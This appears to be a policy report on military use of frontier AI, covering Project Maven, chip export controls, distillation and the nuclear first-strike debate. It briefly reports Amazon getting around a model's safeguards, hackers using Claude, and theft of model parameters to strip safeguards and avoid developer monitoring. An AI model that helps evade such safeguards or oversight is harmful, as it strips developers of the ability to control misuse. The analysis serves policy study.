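By this reasoning, frontier models should spread quickly, because commercial customers pay most of their development cost, but the military advantage from them should spread more slowly, because armed forces have to reorganise their data, training and procedures. This complicates the claim that the best-equipped states gain most, since a large, old organisation has more data and weapons for a model to work with but also more established practices to change.

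The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 and used it on this scale nine years later. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led it, recalled that before such systems analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If those rough figures are right, Amdahl's law implies that a model that only made the analysis ten times faster would have saved less than 3 per cent of the total time. The whole job would have been nearly eight times faster if collection had been sped up tenfold instead.

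Livingstone put Palantir's Maven contract at $1.3 billion, more than six times the ceiling of Anthropic's contract. For 2027, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. However, congressional auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider plan to connect sensors and commanders across the services.

Ordinary office work has the same problem. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent they estimated that they can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. On those systems, they cannot build agents or connect the model to their email.

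Others think that general models will be absorbed much faster than earlier military technology. Maven's vision models needed large sets of labelled military images, whereas a language model can immediately summarise an unfamiliar kind of report, and its users need little training. A model can also help with the slowest part of the job, connecting databases, by writing some of the software. According to Michael, the Pentagon replaced the language model in its main targeting system within a few months, during a war, and users preferred the new models.

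Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, drew the opposite lesson from the same events. She told the BBC that the time needed to remove Claude shows that one cannot simply plug in and run such models. Both views have some force, because eight months is slow for a software company but very fast for a military that often takes a decade to replace equipment.

However, the speed of the change depended on work done over the previous nine years. Maven already had data feeds, trained users and permission to operate on secret networks, so the Pentagon could add a new model quickly. A state without such a system could download a model and still have analysts carrying printouts between terminals. Existing capacity makes a model more valuable here, but the most important capacity is well-organised data and staff who know how to check it, which a state with a large arsenal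 may lack.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that AI has also become integral to modernising targeting in the armed forces of China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain, and that what seemed new in Iran was the scale and pace. According to Sankar, the models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon include Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron. If such a model is good enough for part of the Pentagon's work, a rival with its own version of Maven could use one too.

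## What withholding chips and models denies to China and Russia

The United States bars the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia, and some American companies refuse to serve customers there. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, thinks China's armed forces do not need them. In July 2025 he told CNN that the Chinese military "simply can't rely on" American technology, because Washington could limit the supply at any time. He added that China already had plenty of computing capacity in supercomputers built by its own engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*.

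Huang has a large commercial interest in this view. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was effectively closed to American companies. He has since spoken more cautiously, telling two House committees in December 2026 that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips and would defer to the government on the matter (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).

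Dario Amodei of Anthropic is one of the industry's main advocates of restrictions. He told ChinaTalk that capable models could control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence, and he has raised the possibility of China secretly training a powerful model for its army. His colleague Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends.

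### What the Chinese military uses and seeks

The best public evidence comes from notices inviting companies to bid for work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, help commanders choose targets and, in one case, control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the budgets were small, and many contracts had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The notices show what units wanted, but not whether they got it or whether it worked. The collection also leaves out secret purchases.

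Many newer notices are for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these notices in six months on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds a day. One of the largest contracts went to a company whose machines mostly use Huawei's processors. A senior engineer who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek in its research, but gave no figures for how much this had helped.

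Some Chinese military researchers have doubts about DeepSeek's V3 model, reporting that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Researchers at an artillery academy reportedly considered another model, R1, too large for small drones and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of parameters, so some of the published enthusiasm may come from people who have not worked with the models much.

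The best reply to Huang also centres on DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick point out in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the company trained its models on American-designed chips. The PLA can therefore benefit from those chips without buying any, by using DeepSeek's models. Anything that slows China's commercial developers should eventually slow the PLA too. Huang's argument about reliance does not address this, because Washington can't take back a model that the PLA has already downloaded.

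PLA units also try to buy the chips themselves. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in research on radar and infrared signatures. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines more than 3,800 procurement records. Over 540 name a specific chip, and the buyers came from every major branch of the armed forces, according to WireScreen, Costello's employer. The buyers included units that simulate nuclear explosions, which fits the older pattern at China's nuclear weapons institute.

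Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that these records do not prove that every purchase succeeded. Many concern a single server with eight chips. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the research group C4ADS, lists at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and institutes bought in about six months. Northwestern Polytechnical University, a blacklisted institution that researches missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200s for $123,000 in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips were for its management school, so the purchase may have had nothing to do with weapons.

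Nvidia says it would be "silly" to think that the Chinese military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China has millions of domestic chips to spare (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*). Its spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*). This is a good argument about training a frontier model but a poor one about running a model somebody else has trained. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which need about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes, so it can run the whole model.

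Huang is right that the PLA would rather not depend on American suppliers. Many of its notices require domestic technology, and a Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025) found that PLA-linked organisations were seeking and using Huawei's chips. But the risk of being cut off applies mostly to future deliveries. The United States would find it hard to disable a chip already in China, particularly in a computer with no internet connection. Some units evidently think American chips are worth the trouble of obtaining.

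### Chip exports since 2022

The United States restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, citing China's military modernisation. A year later it extended the rules to weaker chips, more chipmaking equipment and more countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Chinese companies could still rent time on the best chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, which soon became some of the largest importers of those chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that renting appeared to be legal because the rules covered chip sales and did not expressly mention rentals.

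President Trump relaxed the restrictions in December 2025, after reaching an agreement with Xi Jinping. From January 2026 the Commerce Department considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By 11 May the department had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese links, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These figures come from a House committee report relayed by Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026, in Vietnamese).

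Far fewer chips reached their buyers, because Beijing restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending in October 2026. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

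The United States also moved to restrict the renting of computing power that month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100s, and the rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

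China's remaining source of restricted chips is smuggling. By one lawmaker's account, Huang acknowledged in his December testimony that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, though he did not say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). A co-founder of the server company Supermicro is accused of smuggling servers worth $2.5 billion. If the accusations are true, this scheme alone was worth about 1,500 times the purchases C4ADS counted, so published procurement records are a very poor guide to how many restricted chips China has.

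Huang and Amodei disagree about how legal sales affect China's own chipmakers. Huang thinks a ban shelters them from competition, while sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Desmarais reports in *China doesn't need NVIDIA chips for military power, CEO says* that Huang compared the ban to China's limits on rare earth exports, which pushed the United States to develop its own supply. Amodei replied in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry anyway, and that sales would give China a boost during the many years this takes.

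Beijing's behaviour gives some support to each view. It has kept out H200s partly because it fears they would hold back domestic chipmakers, as Huang predicts. But his larger hope is that China will come to depend on American chips, which seems unlikely when its government is refusing them to avoid dependence.

The approved exports also bear on Amodei's warning about a secret army model. The few chips in the PLA's notices could not train one, but by Rizzo's rule of thumb, Tencent's licence alone covered more than enough. The army would presumably have to use a company's data centre. A hundred thousand H200s draw about 70 megawatts, so satellites could probably find the building, but they could not show what the chips were computing. There is no public evidence of such a project, and as far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial companies build China's most capable models. Still, chip controls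 would matter most in this case, because nobody outside China could study the model or measure how good it was.

### How far behind the next-best model is

Withholding a model denies a rival only the difference between that model and the best one it can get elsewhere. China's best alternative is usually a recent Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese companies were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. A year earlier, Amodei had judged that DeepSeek's new model performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older.

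These estimates do not all compare the same things, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. A lag in months is also a poor guide to performance on a particular task. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, had uneven results in Anthropic's tests.

The American lead is much larger in computing power than in model quality. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at roughly three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at about ten to one and treats computing, models and applications as three separate races. The lead in computing matters even if the models are equally good, because a state with five times as many chips can run five times as many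 copies. Most tests miss this advantage because they compare single copies of models. For a state searching a rival's networks for flaws or reading all of its own intelligence files, the extra copies may be worth more than a few months' lead in quality.

Refusing to let China use a model sets China back by the present gap between that model and its own, which is a matter of months. The value of refusing to sell chips depends on how the gap changes over the following years, because having fewer chips limits how many copies of a model China can run and how good its next models will be.

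Washington has also tried to withhold a model by law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the consumer version. A source quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Albergotti reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that officials acted partly because they suspected a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. But Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it, and Amazon had just found a way around the model's safeguards, which is another possible reason for the order. The order is therefore weak evidence that officials thought a few months' lead over China justified such a drastic step.

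### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a better one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and trains the student to give similar ones. The developer needs only an account with access to the teacher, not the teacher's parameters. This spares the developer the expensive work of finding good answers, and if the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn from that too.

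Elbaum, writing for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, argues that distillation is a major reason why the American lead has shrunk. He cites a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. The gap between the top American and Chinese models narrowed from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Voters may not notice differences that matter in hard engineering problems, so the leaderboard probably understates the gap for military work. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests. Chip controls cannot stop this, because the developer of the student model is buying answers rather than hardware.

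A company that wants to distil a frontier model needs a strong model of its own to start with, and the chips to train it. Elbaum tries to show how cheap distillation is by comparing a student model that Stanford researchers made for $600 in 2023 with Meta's Llama, which cost $82,000 to train. The comparison is misleading because the Stanford team built its student from Llama, using answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the cost of training Llama.

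Elbaum accepts that it is hard to measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation. He infers that much of it must, because Chinese companies lack the computing power to discover the same abilities themselves. But there are other explanations. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, and some probably use smuggled ones. Amodei, who has good reason to stress copying, credited DeepSeek in 2025 with innovative efficiency improvements.

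A model trained mostly on another model's answers is unlikely to overtake it. Distillation helps a follower stay a few months behind, which is about where the estimates put China, but it would not by itself put China ahead. It also requires access to the stronger model, so an American company could prevent it by keeping its best model for its own researchers, though it would lose the sales.

Elbaum recommends a compromise that gives the armed forces each new model before the public. An executive order already provides for government access up to 30 days before release. A month is useful for finding and repairing software flaws, but it is much shorter than the time needed to put a model into a weapon or command system.

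### Stealing the parameters

A state that steals a model's parameters has the model itself and does not need to train a student model to imitate it. It can also remove the safeguards and use the model without the developer monitoring it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. OpenAI's staff carried o3 into Los Alamos in briefcases, and a thief with access could carry a model out of a company just as easily.

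In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) gave several reasons why China might try to steal from AI companies. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public at the time, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of software flaws that their models have found and nobody has yet fixed, and these lists would be valuable to China's hackers even without the model. Lohn added that China may also want the training methods and the tacit knowledge of the people who use them.

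Training methods and tacit knowledge may be worth more than the parameters in the long run. A stolen model closes the gap at first, but falls a few months behind when its developer releases the next one. A thief who also learned how the developer trains its models could build the successor, though some of what the staff know is not written down. The thief needs chips in either case. One server is enough to try out a stolen model, but a national hacking service running thousands of copies would need a data centre. Chip controls therefore limit the value of the theft even if they cannot prevent it.

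### A four-month lead and a two-year fielding time

Armed forces need time to put a new model to use. Suppose State A's models are always four months ahead of State B's, and each state needs two years to field a system built around a new model. A starts today and fields its system in month 24. B gets an equally good model in month 4 and fields its system in month 28.

Elbaum says that the Pentagon's advantage evaporates before it can finish integrating a model. B does catch up with A's original model long before month 24, but it then has to integrate its own, so A still fields its system first. In general,

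A's lead in the field = A's lead in models + B's fielding time - A's fielding time

If B needed only one year, it would field its system in month 16, eight months before A. A four-month lead in models therefore gives no advantage over a rival that fields them four months faster. The PLA is clearly trying to be quick, but its deadlines of three to six months are for prototypes and small purchases, so they do not show that it is quicker than the Pentagon.

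The lead may change over time. If AI speeds up AI research, the state with better models will improve them faster. Suppose A now makes progress one and a half times as fast as B. Over two years, B makes 24 months of progress and A makes the equivalent of 36 months at B's pace, so A's lead grows from 4 months to 16. The table shows A's lead in month 24, measured in months of progress at B's pace and assuming both states field new models equally quickly.

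| A's lead in month 24 | Constant lead | Growing lead |
|---|---|---|
| Between the newest models | 4 | 16 |
| In the field, if fielding takes two years | 4 | 4 |
| In the field, if a new model takes three months to install | 4 | 14.5 |

If systems take two years to field, faster research gives A no extra advantage in the field in month 24, because the systems entering service then contain models from month 0. A's 16-month lead reaches the field only in month 48. It arrives much sooner if the armed forces can replace the model in existing systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude in Maven. If only B can do this, its forces would be using a model from month 21 in month 24, while A's would still be using one from month 0. B's model in the field would then be 17 months better than A's, even though A's newest model would be 16 months better than B's.

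The lead also grows only if B cannot copy A. If A releases its models and B can distil each one within four months, the lead in released models stays at about four months however fast A's research goes. A's overall lead can grow only if A keeps its best models to itself or B lacks the chips to keep up. Whether the lead grows is the main question in the debate over chip controls. If it stays constant, the controls protect a few months, which a slow procurement system can easily waste, but if AI research speeds itself up, a shortage of chips now could leave a state years behind later. The factor of one and a half is only an illustration, and no reliable public measurement of the real factor exists.

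Hacking is different because a better model takes hardly any time to field. An intelligence service can use it the day it arrives, so a four-month lead gives the service four months to find flaws that its rival's models would miss.

### Russia: a large arsenal and no frontier developer

Russia and the United States have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, and Russian design bureaus have built missiles, submarines and aircraft for generations. But no Russian company develops frontier models. Sberbank and Yandex train their own models, which are well behind the best American and Chinese ones, and T-Bank, also Russian, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. If an established weapons programme now needed its own frontier developer, Russia's should be visibly struggling.

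There are few visible signs of this so far. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024 and has greatly increased production of attack drones. Russia's best-known recent failure is the Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile that apparently exploded in its silo during a test in September 2024. But the Sarmat was already years late when it first flew in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so a lack of AI models does not explain that delay.

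This is weaker evidence than it looks. Russian engineers designed these weapons before frontier models could have helped much, and an American weapon developed with a lot of help from 2026 models may not appear until the 2030s. Many of the disadvantages of going without these models would also be invisible from outside, such as intelligence files that nobody had time to read or a design that took two years instead of one. Ukraine is also a poor comparison. It has no frontier developer, but it can use American models openly, and the course of the war depends much more on soldiers, shells and drones than on models.

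Much military AI, such as the software in Russia's drones, does not need a frontier model. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone called the V2U used an Nvidia Jetson, a computer module smaller than a credit card, to recognise targets. Such software needs good training footage, which Russia has plenty of, and a cheap chip that is also used in civilian robots and falls outside the controls on data-centre chips.

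Hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service used Claude, even though hacking is the work that Russia's lack of a frontier AI developer should have hindered most. The Russian drone team and the Moscow procurement manager used Claude too. The main disadvantage for them all was exposure to an American company, which a good Russian model would have spared them.

American policy also explains only part of Russia's weakness in AI. Russia had no frontier developer before the controls began, and many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In May 2025 the American government issued guidance warning companies against helping to train models for Russian firms, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The rule of November 2026 makes it harder for those firms to rent chips.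 These measures probably keep Russia from catching up.

For now, Russia can download Chinese models for free, so the models it can use are only a few months behind the frontier, though it may lack the chips to run many copies. This access depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models, which neither Moscow nor Washington controls. If they stopped, whether for profit or because Beijing told them to, China would lose nothing militarily, but Russia would have to ask Beijing for access or fall back on its own much weaker models.

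## Whether AI could remove a rival's nuclear deterrent

Russia has no frontier AI developer, but any rival that invaded it would put its own cities at risk. Even after a nuclear attack on its forces, Russia could probably launch enough surviving missiles to devastate the attacker, which strategists call second-strike capability. A model that helped one state remove another's second-strike capability would have more strategic value than a model in any of the earlier cases, because the victim could no longer answer a nuclear threat with one of its own.

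The most direct way to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent would be a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before it can use them. No state has tried one against a nuclear-armed rival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes a debate over whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more groups.

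### How a second strike limits coercion

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. Winter-Levy told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a dispute between nuclear states depends less on which is stronger than on which cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A powerful state may still get its way on minor matters, but if it threatens its rival's territory or government, the rival has strong reason to take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has given the stronger side much influence over what the weaker state cares about most.

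Ordinary military gains from AI may therefore change little between nuclear powers. If models made American ground forces twice as effective, the United States still could not march on Moscow. The gain would matter in wars over places that neither side would fight a nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake for a nuclear threat to be believable. They expect a state with a large AI lead to win more conflicts of this kind. They argue that a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe, which would be a great strategic loss even if its nuclear arsenal remained intact.

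A stronger state might also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, describes this approach and its main weakness, which is that nobody can predict which demand will provoke a nuclear response.

Earlier predictions that technology would end deterrence have not come true. In 2017, National Review published a warning that several new military technologies could end mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Nine years later, no nuclear power acts as if this has happened. The think tank Defense Priorities argues that technological change has not meaningfully altered restraint between nuclear states, and notes that Russia has not attacked any country under American nuclear protection. This record is reassuring about technologies that spread slowly, but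 it is weaker evidence about a sudden advance.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical paper on the race to build AGI, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage to the attacker if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting it. The smallest gain that would make the strike worthwhile is

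V* = (I + (1 - π)D) / π

If we ignore I, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain is at least as large as D, the devastation of the attacker's own country. At 90 per cent, the gain must be at least a ninth of D, and at 99 per cent, at least a ninety-ninth. Hardly any political aim is worth even a ninth of that devastation, so a state would need to be nearly certain of success. The formula assumes that leaders care only about average outcomes, but most are probably more cautious.

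The paper argues that the race to AGI is different because the loser has no second strike. This conclusion follows from its assumption that AGI would give the winner absolute dominance in every field, but whether AI could give a state such dominance over a nuclear-armed rival is disputed.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most arsenals to destroy, and Britain keeps its whole deterrent on them. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one would gain very little.

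AI may help with the information problem by combining readings from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, and recognising faint patterns that people would miss. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train algorithms to track targets better than people can, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*.

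An algorithm can detect a submarine only if a signal from it reaches a sensor. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and the ocean is getting noisier. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. An attacker would also have to manufacture enough sensors and underwater drones to watch tens of millions of square miles. Most such drones have little endurance, and the rival could sabotage any that entered its waters.

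In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more optimistic about the sensors. He proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, supplemented by laser satellites, since some laser frequencies can detect a submarine 200 metres down. He acknowledges that wakes are visible only in certain conditions, that the lasers need clear weather, and that a position found by either method soon goes out of date. An hour after a satellite sees it, a submarine moving at 9 km an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres, and after a day the area grows to almost 150,000 square kilometres. Pimpale therefore thinks only underwater drones could track submarines consistently, and he expects AI to help engineers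 build more capable ones.

American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s is a partial precedent. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States could detect and track almost all of them. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at this than most people realise, but not that it was ever good enough for a complete first strike. The Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, so the American advantage came partly from geography, which AI cannot change. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

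### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI could probably help more to find these launchers than it could at sea, because much of the problem is a shortage of analysts. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than people can examine. It also has many pictures of the launchers to train an algorithm on, since China drives them through Beijing in parades.

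Faster analysis greatly reduces the area an attacker has to hit. A truck moving at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 40 km after an hour, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After six minutes the area is only 50 square kilometres (less in practice, since trucks mostly keep to roads). But the truck keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. If the flight takes half an hour, the truck can go 20 km, which leaves an area of over 1,200 square kilometres even if the analysis is instantaneous. Firing from a submarine close to the coast could cut the flight time to ten minutes and the area to about 140 square kilometres. Faster analysis cannot reduce the area further, so the attacker would need faster weapons or a way to redirect them in flight.

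The defender often has cheap countermeasures. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the launchers faster. In a crisis it could destroy the satellites overhead, although this would be provocative. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many of these measures require no advanced technology, so a state far behind in AI can still use them.

AI can also help the side that is hiding its forces. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal described "fog of war machines" that would plan deception automatically, in War on the Rocks. Geist and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, return to the idea in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such a system could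 coordinate decoys, time movements to avoid satellites and generate false radio traffic. It might also reveal a few real forces to make the rest of the picture more confusing.

The RAND researchers also give a mathematical reason for doubting that AI will make everything visible. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. But an attacker planning to destroy every launcher needs more than a good approximation, and the defender can deliberately make the problem harder. The researchers' stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* similarly judged in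 2021 that AI was much better than people at finding things in a cluttered scene but could be fooled in various ways.

Pimpale says that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that the only weapons in unknown positions are those on a few submarines at sea. A surprise attack would therefore not have to search for the launchers. Russia and China could counter this by keeping some launchers on patrol at all times, which would cost money but require no new technology.

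### Missile defence

A state would not have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear missiles in a first strike if it could shoot down the ones that survived. AI could help predict a missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys and speed up decisions after a launch. However, the algorithms would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, which the rival could corrupt by making its missile tests misleading.

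The remaining limits on missile defence are physics and the number of interceptors a state can produce. The defence has under half an hour to find and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States has 44 interceptors designed for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of hitting its target at 55 per cent. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile, and they succeeded or failed independently, it would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping each missile. But it would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, and its chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 per cent.

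Pimpale's solution is to build thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The forum post estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because at any moment most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. On that estimate, 100,000 interceptors could destroy about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, but far fewer modern missiles that finish their powered flight sooner. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not a full Russian attack.

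Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles. A state could also smuggle a weapon into its rival's territory before a war began.

### Disabling command systems

The last route is to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the forces. This is more of an information problem than the other three routes, and AI models already hack simulated networks very well. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centres and communications links. An attacker that found hidden weaknesses in several of them might delay a response long enough to destroy more of the rival's weapons.

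A short delay could matter a great deal, because Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply, while missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive in under ten. But he thinks hackers are unlikely to disable warning systems outright and more likely to cause confusion. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are not connected to a network and rely on fairly old technology, so nobody can hack them directly. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, so an attacker who knows exactly where they are may still be unable to destroy them.

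Such an operation would also be hard to prepare. The attacker would probably have to remain undetected inside the rival's most closely guarded networks for a long time, and models have improved least at avoiding detection. The attacker could not test its program on the real network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to use a copy, which could be no more accurate than the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

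Some states have also arranged to retaliate without an order. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for use if the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. By most accounts it would have given local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

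### The arithmetic of a complete first strike

If a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To raise this to 95 per cent, the attacker would need to reduce the chance of missing each launcher to about 1 in 2,000. Smaller arsenals are more vulnerable. With 20 launchers and the same 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has an 82 per cent chance of destroying the whole force.

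In practice the outcomes would not be independent. In each row of the table, every launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, so on average one of the 100 survives.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all 100 are destroyed | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | Usually one or two survive |
| One shared fault saves every launcher or none | 99% | All 100 survive |
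| Tracking works very well nine times in ten (99.9% each) and less well one time in ten (90.9% each) | 81% | One or two survive, or about nine if tracking worked less well |
| Exactly one launcher always escapes | 0% | One survives |

Tracking failures are likely to happen together if the attacker follows every launcher with the same satellites and algorithm. This raises the chance of complete success, but a single deception could also save a large part of the rival's force. The last row would apply if the attacker could watch only 99 launchers at a time, so that following one meant losing another. The effect is similar if the first explosions give the remaining crews enough warning to launch.

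Shared failures have the opposite effect when an attacker relies on several shots at the same target. Suppose each launcher has one missile with one warhead, and the attacker can fire four interceptors at any missile that survives, each with the present 55 per cent accuracy. If the interceptors fail independently, the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 37 to 96 per cent, which strongly supports Pimpale's view that missile defence is what makes the scheme viable. But if a decoy that fools one interceptor fools all four, the extra shots achieve nothing, and the chance is only 64 per cent.

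An attacker could not rehearse the strike, so it could not know which of these figures was right. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not be confident enough to act. The 1 per cent in the formula is only an estimate, and the defender has a strong incentive to make it wrong.

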